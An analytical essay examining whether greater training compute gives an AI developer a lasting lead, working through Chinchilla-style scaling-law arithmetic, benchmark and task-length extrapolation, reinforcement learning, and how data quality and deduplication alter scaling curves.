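# Does scale secure a lasting lead in AI, and how much does data quality matter?

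## Stating the claim so that it can be tested

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, are companies whose models perform at or near the best level reached at a given date. Training such models takes enormous amounts of computing power and text, and many people believe that whoever spends most on the two will gain a lead that rivals cannot overcome. Others reply that poor training data and diminishing returns limit what the money buys, and that rivals soon offer the same abilities for less. The disagreement is hard to settle as it stands because the claim combines several statements that need different evidence.

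### How a developer trains a language model

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are adjustable numbers, billions of them in a large model. During training, software runs text through the model, compares the probabilities with the token that actually came next, and adjusts each parameter slightly to make that token more likely. It repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens.

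Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. The loss is 2.3 if that probability was one in ten, 0.69 if it was one in two, and zero if it was 1. Developers average this over text they kept out of training. No model can reach an average of zero on real text, since even a perfect reader cannot know how a stranger's sentence will end. The reducible loss is the part above the lowest possible average, which a better model could remove.

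Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, used a rule of thumb that is still handy: about six operations per parameter per token. Two of the six run the model forwards (a multiplication and an addition for each parameter), and the other four work backwards to find how each parameter should move. So

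training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens processed.

The largest model had 1.5 billion parameters and the dataset had about 23 billion tokens, so one pass of the dataset through that model would take roughly 2 × 10²⁰ operations.

After this process, a model only continues text. Developers then use post-training to make it follow instructions, for instance by rewarding the kinds of answer that people prefer.

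Two imaginary companies make the claim about scale concrete. Developer A trains with ten times the compute of Developer B, a follower, or developer that trains behind the frontier. The example first assumes that they are otherwise equal, with the same methods, pool of text and start date. By the formula above, A can use the extra compute to train a model with ten times the parameters, to train on ten times the tokens, or to increase both, for example by 3.2 times each. The question is what A gains from the extra compute and how long the gain lasts.

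### Where the belief came from

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use more computation are the most effective in the end, by a large margin. In computer chess, the program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had spent years building human understanding of the game into their programs. Sutton found the same pattern in Go some 20 years later, and in speech recognition and computer vision. He attributed it to the falling price of computation. Researchers, he argued, plan as if their computing power will stay the same, but far more becomes available.

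This essay compares methods and doesn't address which developer would win, though people often cite it in support of big spenders. Sutton's explanation even favours B a little, because if computation keeps getting cheaper, B can later buy the same amount for less than A pays today.

Kaplan and colleagues trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on datasets from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They found that loss fell along a smooth curve (a power law) as model size, data or compute grew, as long as neither of the other two limited the improvement. A formula fitted to past training runs in this way is called a scaling law, and it lets a developer estimate the result of a large run before paying for it. Kaplan and colleagues noted that returns diminish, since doubling the parameters cut the loss by only about 5 percent, and that the curve must eventually flatten because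 text is never fully predictable. They left open whether a lower loss would make models better at tasks that people care about.

A third writer, Aschenbrenner (2024), turned the curve into a forecast about companies and states in *SITUATIONAL AWARENESS*, a series of essays published after he left OpenAI. He wrote that the industry's plans had grown within a year from $10 billion computing clusters to trillion-dollar ones. The chapter *I. From GPT-4 to AGI* uses public estimates of the compute behind OpenAI's models, which rose from about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP for GPT-2 in 2019 to between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4 in 2023. He compared the models' progress over those four years to going from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-schooler. With every further tenfold increase in compute, he wrote, models "predictably, reliably get better".

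The tenfold increase in that sentence is in *effective* compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. Aschenbrenner estimated that each grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold, so by his estimate about half of the growth in effective compute comes from better methods. He counted the gains from post-training separately, citing one result in which human raters liked a small post-trained model as much as a model over 100 times larger without post-training. He also warned that developers were running out of web text, much of which he considered junk, and that without new techniques their models would plateau "despite the massive investments". He expected developers to find such techniques. Situational Awareness therefore argues that performance depends on better methods as well as more spending.

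### The denial

The best-known statement of the opposite view is a leaked document by a researcher at Google, one of the richest developers. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published it that May in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. In business, a moat is whatever keeps competitors away from a company's customers. Patel and Ahmad stressed that the document was one employee's opinion and that they disagreed with it.

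The researcher's evidence came from what happened after the parameters of LLaMA, a model trained by Meta, leaked onto the internet in March 2023. The leak made LLaMA in effect an open-weight model, one that anybody can download and run. Within weeks outsiders had fine-tuned it, continuing its training briefly on small, carefully chosen datasets. One group spent $300 and another $100. When the makers of the $100 model, Koala, asked people to compare it with ChatGPT, people preferred Koala or had no preference more than half the time. From this the researcher argued that nobody would pay for a restricted product when a free one was about as good, and that secrecy would not help because Google's staff kept leaving for other companies and taking what they knew with them. One of the document's headings reads "Data quality scales better than data size".

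Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The $100 paid for the last stage of training on a model whose main training Meta had paid for. Vicuna, the $300 model, was trained on ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online, a form of distillation (training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model). The cheap followers therefore depended on two expensive leaders. The Koala figure also counts every undecided user in Koala's favour, and the researcher admitted that the method used to judge Vicuna was suspect. These weaknesses don't quite rescue A, because if B catches up by borrowing, it has still caught up. But the borrowing casts doubt on whether B could ever overtake A.

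### Four premises

None of the writers who inspired the belief in scale actually made the whole claim. Put together from its parts, it needs four premises:

1. Performance rises predictably with compute and data.
2. The richest developer can buy more of both than anyone else.
3. Followers cannot catch up fast enough to spoil the lead.
4. A gap in measured performance is a gap in what matters.

If all four hold, the richest developer gets a dominant lead. If any fails, the conclusion no longer follows, although it might still be true for another reason.

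Critics who point to poor data or diminishing returns are disputing Premise 1. The data objection is more direct, because a scaling law fitted to one kind of text may not hold if the next trillion tokens are worse. Kaplan and colleagues themselves found that returns fall off when model size grows and data does not. Diminishing returns reduce A's reward, but the curve can still be perfectly predictable. A flat curve also works against B. If ten times the compute gives A only a slightly lower loss, B still needs ten times the compute to match it using the same methods and data.

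Hardly anybody disputes Premise 2. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) put the AI-related capital spending of Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft at $207 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up from $113 billion a year earlier, with close to $750 billion expected for the full year. But all four companies are spending heavily at once. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) lists plans of about $220 billion for Amazon, $200 billion for Alphabet (Google's parent company), $175 billion for Microsoft and $150 billion for Meta. The biggest spender therefore plans to spend less than 50% more than the smallest. A's tenfold compute advantage over B is far larger, so the example favours the claim that scale secures a lasting lead. If ten times the compute does not secure one, a budget about half as large again will hardly do so.

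These budgets are at best a rough guide to training compute, because data centres also run finished models for customers, and because companies that own chips sometimes sell computing power to rivals, who use it to train their own models. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026), Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, and it buys computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with it.

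The Google researcher argued mainly against Premise 3, citing the leaked parameters, the cheap fine-tuning and the departing staff. At least one leading developer seems unsure of it too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's share prospectus as a claim that the company will lose to its rivals unless it achieves "closing the loop", meaning that its AI systems take over the work of improving AI. A prospectus is supposed to list dangers, so this is limited evidence, but it suggests that Anthropic does not expect spending alone to keep it ahead, even with computing commitments of roughly $800 billion.

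The argument that AI will become a commodity is an argument against Premise 4. Commoditisation happens when products become interchangeable, so that competition pushes their price towards cost. A critic can accept that A's model is better and will stay better for years, but still deny that A gains much from this, because customers may have no use for the difference.

### What "lead" means

People interpret the phrase "what matters" in premise 4 differently. Some mean a higher score on benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions developers use to compare models. Others mean market position: customers, revenue and profit. Aschenbrenner was mostly concerned with strategic advantage, the power of one state (or conceivably one company) to impose its will on others. A score belongs to a model, a market position to a company and a strategic advantage usually to a country, so the United States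 could hold a strategic lead while no American developer had a lasting lead over the others.

Suppose A's model leads on a benchmark, answering 90 percent of the questions correctly to B's 85 percent. If most customers want help with routine letters, and both models write those equally well, A's higher score gives it no advantage in that market. B might even sell more, because it already has a popular product to put its model into. Higher spending does not reliably bring a stronger market position either. *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza* (Business Standard, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Meta raised its planned capital spending for the year to as much as $145 billion, and its shares fell by more than 6 percent. Meta had no cloud computing business through which to sell the capacity, and its AI app had been slow to attract users. Google raised its budget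 on the same day and its shares rose, because its cloud sales had reached $20 billion in the quarter.

A country's strategic advantage can be larger or smaller than its developers' lead in scores or customers. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner recalled the Gulf War, in which a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in 100 hours of ground fighting. He then argued that AI systems far smarter than people would compress decades of military research into a few years, so that a lead of one to three years in AI could be worth as much as the coalition's lead was. If the systems improved fast enough, a lead of a few months might be enough. This argument depends on AI speeding up military research that much. Without the speed-up, a three-month lead in AI would be worth about three months, but with it, a gap too small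 for any customer to notice could decide a war. Aschenbrenner also thought that China could steal the parameters of American models. In that case, the developer with the best score and the most customers would give its country no strategic advantage, because the other side would have the same model.

The claim that scale *reliably* brings a lead is about most cases, so a single success or failure does little to settle it. A failure can still help make the claim more precise. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Google looked far behind, and by Aschenbrenner's account it needed about a year and a half to become a serious competitor again. He attributed the delay to Google not yet having concentrated its efforts on AI. The claim is more plausible if "scale" means the compute a company actually trains with rather than the compute it could buy.

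A *dominant* lead is one so large and lasting that no rival can match the leader in the period that matters. Anyone who calls a lead dominant therefore has to specify that period, which depends on the kind of lead. For a market position, it is at least as long as A needs to earn back the cost of training. For a strategic advantage, it could be the few months of Aschenbrenner's fastest scenario, or many years if AI speeds up military research less than he expected. If B reaches the same level of performance six months after A, that lag might be too short for A to recover its costs but long enough to be a military concern.

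## Estimating what more compute buys

Premise 1 says that performance rises predictably with compute and data, so we can estimate A's advantage over B by assuming compute budgets for both. Suppose B trains with 10²⁵ FLOP, about what public estimates give for GPT-4, and A trains with 10²⁶. We can use a scaling law to calculate the difference in their losses, but predicting how much better A's answers would be is harder and much less certain.

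### The Chinchilla law

Most estimates start from a formula published by DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this curve to their final losses:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

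N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 is the floor, the lowest average loss any model could reach. The fraction with N is the loss added because a model of limited size cannot capture every pattern in text, however well it is trained. The fraction with D is the loss added because training covers a limited amount of text in a limited number of steps. The two fractions together are the reducible loss. Doubling the parameters cuts the size fraction by about 21 percent, and doubling the tokens cuts the data fraction by about 18 percent. If a developer increases only parameters or only tokens, the other fraction soon makes up most of the reducible loss.

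This changed the advice on how to use a compute budget. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended putting extra compute mainly into larger models, with ten times the compute going to 5.5 times the parameters but only 1.8 times the tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. By their formula, Gopher's reducible loss was about 0.27, of which 0.22 came from too little data. Chinchilla's was about 0.23, split more evenly between model size and data. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions from 57 academic subjects, while Gopher scored 60 percent. Chinchilla was also cheaper to run because it was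 a quarter of the size.

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the earlier result on the learning-rate schedule, which sets how strongly training adjusts the parameters at each stage. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every run, which made short runs perform worse than they could have. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced the result mainly to a simpler cause, the omission of embedding parameters, which store a representation of each token and make up a large share of a small model. When they left these parameters out of the Chinchilla formula too, over the same range of small models, they got nearly the same advice as Kaplan and colleagues. They also trained five tiny models and found that the counting convention mattered far more than the schedule. The omission had seemed harmless, but it misdirected the design of models more than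 a hundred times larger.

The Chinchilla recipe comes to about 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio gives the lowest loss only for a fixed training budget. Developers now train small models on far more text than that because small models are cheaper to run. A might therefore use part of its advantage to lower its running costs, which would leave its loss higher than the calculation below suggests.

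### The difference in loss between A and B

If a developer always divides its compute in the best way, both fractions shrink at the same rate and the formula can be written in terms of compute alone. The new exponent is the product of the two old ones divided by their sum, which gives 0.155 before rounding. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use the result in this form, with C for the training compute in FLOP:

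L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

The first term, the reducible loss, is 0.143 for B and 0.100 for A, which makes the total losses 1.843 and 1.800. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the reducible loss by 30 percent, but the absolute gain shrinks as less loss remains. The first increase removes 0.043, the next 0.030 and the one after that 0.021. Halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times the compute.

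Ignoring the floor leads to wrong estimates. The formula of Kaplan and colleagues had no floor, so its loss falls by about 11 percent with every tenfold increase in compute, all the way toward zero. The formula fitted their small models well, but extended far enough it implies a model that predicts text better than is possible. The 30 percent reduction from B to A likewise applies only to the part of the loss above the floor. Taking 30 percent off B's whole loss would put A at 1.29, far below the floor. More than nine tenths of the total loss is irreducible, so the 2.3 percent fall in the total understates A's gain.

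Nobody knows exactly where the floor is. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a published chart and refitted the formula. They found that the original fitting software had stopped too early, and that the stated margins of error were so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs. Their corrected fit has a floor of 1.82 and exponents of 0.35 and 0.37. With these constants, B's reducible loss is about 0.095 and A's about 0.063. The amounts are a third smaller than before, but the relative gain is much the same, at 34 percent, and halving the reducible loss takes about 50 times the compute. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fits the same kind of curve to another collection of web text and finds a floor of about 1.87. The constants therefore depend on the dataset. The calculation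 also assumes that A's extra tokens are as good as the ones it already had.

A more serious problem is extrapolation beyond the range of the data. Hoffmann and colleagues varied model size at fixed compute budgets ranging from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. B's budget is more than 3,000 times the top of that range, and A's more than 30,000 times. Their advice on model size held up when they trained Chinchilla with about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, but that was a single run. They also saw signs of curvature at high budgets that their formula leaves out.

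In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, Li and Maddison (2026) tested how well the formula extrapolates within the original data. The formula described the runs well when fitted to all of them. When they fitted it only to runs that used less compute and predicted runs with up to 50 times as much, the predictions were noticeably worse, and the errors grew as the gap widened. They propose a different formula, based on a simplified mathematical model of training, which predicted losses better at up to 1,000 times the compute it was fitted on. But their largest runs used about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a hundred-thousandth of B's budget. The 30 percent is a reasonable central estimate, but the curve can't give a precise figure for models of A's size.

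### From loss to benchmark scores

A difference of 0.043 in loss means that A's model gives the correct next token about 4 percent more probability than B's, on a geometric average. If every token improved by that much, hardly any user would notice. But most of the tokens in that average are easy, such as the end of a common phrase, and both models already predict them well. A few depend on knowing a fact or getting a calculation right. If the entire difference came from one token in a hundred, the probability of the correct answer on those tokens could rise from 1 percent to about 70 percent. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of elementary arithmetic, which makes up little of the text but which a model can predict only by learning the rules. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) identifies two reasons why loss is a poor guide to particular abilities: this averaging, and the fact that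 no single simple curve fits the way all tasks improve.

Scores on many benchmarks follow an S-shaped curve as loss falls. Weak models guess, so slightly better ones score about the same. After that, small improvements in loss bring many more correct answers, until the model gets few questions wrong and the score flattens. Gundlach and colleagues fitted such a curve to MMLU scores, inferring each model's loss from the Chinchilla formula instead of measuring it. Their curve levels off at 80 percent only because no model in their data scored higher.

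A team at Apple left out the intermediate step. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue that going from compute to loss and then from loss to score adds the errors of both steps. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and related compute directly to accuracy on twelve benchmarks:

−ln(score) = a / C^α

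The constants a and α differ between benchmarks. On multiple-choice tests, the score counts only success above random guessing. When fitted to smaller runs, the curve predicted the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times the compute and was off by 2 percentage points on average.

Their formula shows why the same extra compute can look valuable on one test and worthless on another. For illustration, the table assumes that a tenfold increase in compute reduces the left-hand side by 30 percent, as it does the reducible loss.

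| B's score | A's score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 3 |
| 10% | 20% | 10 |
| 37% | 50% | 13 |
| 70% | 78% | 8 |
| 95% | 96.5% | 1.5 |

In the last row A gains only a point and a half, but it makes 30 percent fewer mistakes. Whether that matters depends on how many things have to go right in a row. If a model completes each step of a task correctly with probability p, and one mistake ruins the task, it completes t steps with probability p^t. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this to work out the longest task that a model completes with a success rate s:

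length ≈ ln(s) / ln(p)

Model B gets each step right 95 percent of the time, so it can complete a 13-step task about half the time. Model A, at 96.5 percent per step, can complete a 19-step task equally often. A can therefore handle tasks nearly 50 percent longer, although the two models would score almost the same on a test of single steps.

The formula assumes that mistakes are independent and that models never correct them. To see what happens in practice, Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, and asked them to keep a running total as words came up. The task needs no outside knowledge or planning. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but the larger ones stayed accurate for many more turns. Models also made more mistakes when the context contained their own earlier mistakes, and increasing model size did not fix this. Sinha and colleagues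 did not try to fit a scaling law because they had at most four sizes from any one model family.

Small gains are easier to see on long tasks, but the returns to compute still diminish. When mistakes are rare, halving the error rate per step doubles the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate. If step errors fall at the same rate as reducible loss, A still needs about 90 times the compute to double that length.

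These predictions also have a mixed record. According to Krajewski and colleagues, OpenAI forecast GPT-4's average result on a set of programming problems from models trained with a thousandth of the compute, although performance on some individual problems fell before it rose as models got larger. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) lists several studies in which loss failed to predict benchmark scores. Forecasts are most reliable for averages over many questions and probably least reliable for when a particular ability will first appear.

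### Whether returns are falling

Shukla (2025), in *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, argues that the returns to more compute have fallen almost to nothing. He plotted models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, against their training compute and concluded that each further tenfold increase adds only 1 to 2 percentage points. In his more detailed figures, the gain per tenfold increase falls from about 12 points at 10²⁵ FLOP to 3 at 10²⁶ and less than 1 beyond 10²⁷. The estimate of 1 to 2 points therefore describes the increase beyond A's compute, and his curve still rises by about 5 points between B and A.

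The essay is weak evidence that scaling is reaching a limit. Shukla fitted his curve to just two models and gave it a ceiling near 95 percent, so the predicted gains had to shrink towards zero regardless of what larger models can do. He also used 0.34 as the exponent for compute, but in the Chinchilla formula that is the exponent for model size, and the one for compute is about 0.155. He is right, though, that a model that already answers nine in ten questions correctly cannot gain many more points on that test.

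Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), by contrast, show no sign of a slowdown. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines results from many benchmarks into this single score. According to its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the best score rose from about 142 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, nearly twice the earlier rate.

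Both findings can hold. MMLU-Pro has a maximum score, whereas the ECI can keep rising as harder benchmarks replace those that models have nearly solved. Shukla also measured progress per tenfold increase in compute, while the ECI trend measures progress per year. Gundlach and colleagues cite compute growth of about five times a year between 2010 and 2022, and Aschenbrenner estimated roughly threefold annual growth. At such rates, a steady gain of 15 points a year means that each 15 points takes three to five times as much compute as the last. Returns per FLOP can therefore fall steeply while the ECI rises steadily, as long as developers keep multiplying the compute they use.

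Compute accounts for only part of this rise, however. If compute grows three- to fivefold a year, a tenfold increase takes 17 to 25 months, and the ECI rises by some 20 to 30 points in that time. A would lead B by less than that, because training methods and data also improved in those months, and B can use those improvements too. Gundlach and colleagues assume that better methods alone multiply the effect of a given amount of compute by 2.8 every year. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) separates the same two effects in professional work. Newer models cut the time that people needed for consulting, data analysis and management tasks, but the trend over release dates combines extra compute with improvements unrelated to scale.

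The growth in task length gives a sense of how large the other contributions may be. Sinha and colleagues cite a finding by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that the software tasks the best models complete half the time have doubled in length about every seven months, or more than tripled each year. If the error rate per step fell only as fast as reducible loss, a fivefold annual increase in compute would lengthen tasks by less than 30 percent a year. Either the error rate falls much faster than loss, or most of the growth has come from something other than larger training runs on text.

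### Reinforcement learning and answer-time compute

One candidate is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics or coding exercises, and training adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. The Chinchilla formula has no term for the compute used to produce and check these attempts. The formula's floor does not apply either, because it concerns the prediction of human text, and a model trained this way can learn things that nobody wrote down. Gundlach and colleagues otherwise expect small developers to converge with large ones, but they are uncertain whether their argument holds for reinforcement learning. They note that in competitive games, a player with ever more compute might keep extending its lead, at least until both sides approach perfect play.

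Developers often use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason at length before answering, which takes more compute for each answer. The gains can be large. Sinha and colleagues tested how many steps of the running-total task models could complete in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3, made by a Chinese developer, failed at four steps when it had to answer at once. R1, the version of the same model trained to reason first, completed more than 100. GPT-5 completed over 2,100, and the next best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, completed 432. Reasoning models were also no longer thrown off by their earlier mistakes. These comparisons show that the method works, but not what ten times as much reinforcement learning would add, because nobody varied the amount. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2025 projection that progress in reasoning models would slow significantly. The ECI has kept up its pace since then,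 although its scores don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

The returns to answer-time compute are easier to measure. Krajewski and colleagues let models try programming problems repeatedly and counted a problem as solved if any attempt passed. The quantity −ln(score) fell as a power of the number of attempts, so each doubling of attempts cut it by a similar proportion. It fell faster for models with more training compute, so A gains more from each extra attempt than B does. This scoring is generous because it assumes that the correct attempt can be identified. Programmers can run tests to find working code, but there is no such test for legal advice.

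*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) reports that once a model has produced most of the different answers it can, further attempts are largely repeats and add less and less. More compute can also make results worse, for instance when a model wrongly criticises a correct answer, or when several copies working together pass on the same error. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) looks at long tasks and splits the average gain from further computation into the share of tasks that improve and the size of their improvement. In its fitted formula, once gains are small, halving the average gain cuts the share of improving tasks to less than a third of its previous level. The remaining benefit is then concentrated in a few tasks, where the extra computation may be well worth paying for even though the average gain is modest.

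B could in principle use more answer-time compute to make up for its smaller training run. Gundlach and colleagues use a simple model in which the two are interchangeable, so that halving training compute and doubling answer-time compute gives the same performance. On that assumption, B matches A by using ten times as much compute on each answer. According to the survey, however, the benefit normally ends with the query, unless the developer stores the result or trains the model on it. B therefore has to run the extra computation for every question, while A does its extra training only once. B may find that acceptable for a single valuable problem, such as a proof or a drug candidate, but it would be ruinously expensive for millions of routine questions a day.

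## Correcting the estimate for data quality

A's lead of 0.043 in loss assumes that the extra text A trains on is as good as the text B already has, which is probably not true. A developer that needs three times as many tokens uses the best text first, then has to accept worse text or train on the same pages again. Several studies have tried to measure how much this hurts performance, and they disagree about whether the effect stays the same as models grow.

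### What counts as poor text

Data quality is how much a model learns from a token of training text, compared with a token of a reference dataset. Text can be low in quality because it contains noise, such as garbled characters or leftover web code, or because it duplicates text already in the dataset. Clean, unique text can still contain almost no information, as with a page of advertising slogans, and well-written text can be false. Good text may also have little relevance to the model's intended tasks, as with court rulings for a model meant to write software. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore separates raw tokens from "effective information", and *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (2026) recommends that researchers report how they selected their text as well as how much they used.

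These faults need different remedies, and a remedy for one can make another worse. Before training, a developer can strictly filter out documents judged to be poor. This removes the advertising but leaves less text, so the developer has to repeat more of what remains.

Falsehood is a special case because loss does not measure it. A model that has learned a common error will predict pages containing that error well. Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, list factuality as one dimension of quality, but none of their 23 datasets isolates it. They did find that relevance matters. When they tested models on many kinds of text, from patents to film subtitles, the filters that worked best on one kind were often not the best on another.

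### A scaling law with a term for quality

Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, added quality to the Chinchilla formula as a single number Q:

L = E + a / N^α + b / (D^β × Q^γ)

As before, N is the number of parameters, D the number of tokens and E the floor, while a and b are fitted constants. Q is 1 for clean, representative text and approaches 0 as the text gets worse. The exponent γ determines how strongly quality affects the loss. When Q = 1, the formula is the ordinary Chinchilla law.

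They propose two ways to estimate Q. If a developer can count the corrupted items, Q is one minus the corrupted share, so a dataset with 10 percent corruption has Q = 0.9. For faults that are harder to count, the developer calculates a deficiency score Δ, a weighted sum of noise, narrow coverage, repetition and machine-written text, and sets Q = e^(−Δ). The second method can cover almost any fault, but somebody has to choose the weights. The experiments used only the first method.

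For those experiments, Subramanyam and colleagues took a cleaned collection of web pages, treated it as perfect, and spoiled up to 50 percent of the documents by replacing half the tokens in each with random ones. They then trained a small language model, with roughly 100 million parameters, on 100 million, 1 billion or 10 billion tokens at seven levels of quality, running each combination three times for a total of 63 runs. They did another 63 runs on translation from English to German, blanking out half the tokens in the spoiled sentence pairs. The best fit was β = 0.396 and γ = 0.401 for language modelling, and β = 0.250 and γ = 0.173 for translation.

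When Q is halved, a developer needs 2^(γ/β) times as many tokens to keep D^β × Q^γ, and therefore the loss, the same. This factor is 2.0 for language modelling and 1.6 for translation.

The low values of γ do not by themselves support Subramanyam and colleagues' conclusion that models are robust to moderate corruption. By their formula, a dataset is worth D × Q^(γ/β) clean tokens, and for language modelling γ/β is almost exactly 1, so the model learned about as much as it would have without the spoiled documents. In translation, a spoiled sentence pair kept about a quarter of its value, perhaps because the model could still learn from the surviving words how the two languages correspond.

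If each token teaches a model half as much, each operation spent on it also achieves half as much. So if A's text has half the quality of B's, A's tenfold compute advantage is effectively only fivefold, and its lead in loss shrinks by about a quarter. By this formula, moderately poor data makes A's lead smaller and more expensive, but A would lose it entirely only if its text had a tenth of the quality of B's.

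The formula may favor A too much, though. On the largest dataset, with 10 billion tokens, halving Q raised the measured loss by 0.087 on average, while the fitted formula gives an increase of only 0.050. The formula closely matches the measurements on the two smaller datasets. One possible reason for the gap on the largest dataset is that a small model wastes some of its limited capacity on noise, but this can't be checked with only one model size per task.

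### Coefficient or exponent

In this law, quality changes only the coefficient of the data term, replacing b with b / Q^γ and leaving β the same. Lowering b is equivalent to multiplying the number of tokens by a fixed factor. With the Chinchilla exponent of 0.28, text that lowers b by 10 percent has the same effect as 46 percent more tokens, whether the dataset has a billion tokens or ten trillion. If better text raised β instead, its advantage would grow with scale. Raising β from 0.28 to 0.29 would have the same effect as 2.1 times as many tokens at a billion and 2.9 times as many at ten trillion.

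If only B has text with a better coefficient, its advantage is equivalent to a fixed multiple of compute, and A can match it by buying that much more. If only B has text with a better exponent, the multiple A needs grows as both companies scale up. If both companies have the better text, a better coefficient shrinks their reducible losses by the same proportion, which narrows the gap between them. A better exponent raises the return on additional compute, which helps A because it has more compute.

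Ardalani and colleagues tested which of the two changes in practice. They made 14 datasets by filtering about 3 trillion tokens of English web text, and 9 more by having a language model rewrite pages from it as encyclopedia-style articles, questions and answers, or textbook chapters. Some of the 9 also included original text. The team trained over 2,000 models, with 100 million to 8 billion parameters, and fitted a separate law to each dataset. Changing the text shifted the coefficients, the exponents and the floor, whereas earlier research had found that changing a model's design mainly shifts the coefficients.

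The table shows some of their fits. Lower coefficients (a and b) and higher exponents (α and β) are better. The first three changes build on one another, while the last two start from a separate baseline.

| Change to the text | a (size) | α (size) | b (data) | β (data) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing offensive pages | 1,012 → 6,415 | 0.26 → 0.44 | 1,537 → 643 | 0.23 → 0.18 |
| Removing badly formatted pages | 6,415 → 3,212 | 0.44 → 0.39 | 643 → 442 | 0.18 → 0.17 |
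| Removing exact duplicates | 3,212 → 2,472 | 0.39 → 0.34 | 442 → 157 | 0.17 → 0.16 |
| Rewriting everything as questions and answers | 3,367 → 14,378 | 0.38 → 0.47 | 4,202 → 1,586 | 0.32 → 0.29 |
| Rewriting a third of it this way | 3,367 → 5,445 | 0.38 → 0.41 | 4,202 → 4,791 | 0.32 → 0.34 |

In every row, a coefficient and its exponent move in the same direction, so when one improves, the other worsens. Deduplication cut the data coefficient by almost two-thirds but slightly lowered the exponent, so its advantage shrinks as the dataset grows. Both filters had the same effect on the data term, although removing offensive pages also raised the size exponent substantially. Rewriting a third of the text improved both exponents but worsened both coefficients, so it should help mainly at large scale.

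As a result, the curves for different datasets often cross. The best dataset for a small model may not be the best for a large one, so a developer that chooses its training text through small experiments can choose wrongly. The ideal number of training tokens per parameter also depends on the dataset. Meta trained Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. At that amount of compute, the ideal number of tokens per parameter differed between datasets by a factor of up to 182.

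Deduplication gave the largest reported reduction in compute. Removing exact copies left 83 percent of the text and cut the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of 100, and removing near-copies as well raised that factor to 300. Other filters helped less. Keeping only web pages with high PageRank scores, which are based on the links pointing to a page, worked no better than keeping them all. Mixtures of rewritten and original text worked better than either kind alone, but the best ratio depended on scale. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports that the benefit of adding derived text, such as rewrites, to a fixed stock of fresh text levels off, and does so sooner for larger models.

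A hundredfold saving would more than cancel A's advantage if B removed duplicates and A did not. But A is unlikely to skip such an easy step, and the figure is doubtful. Ardalani and colleagues estimated the savings from curves that they extended as far as 10³⁵ FLOP, while their largest runs used only about 4 × 10²¹. When they removed duplicates, the fitted floor on loss also fell from 0.50 to 0.05, which is implausibly low for real text. In an appendix, they report that the standard fit gave a floor near zero for 59 percent of their pairings of training and test text.

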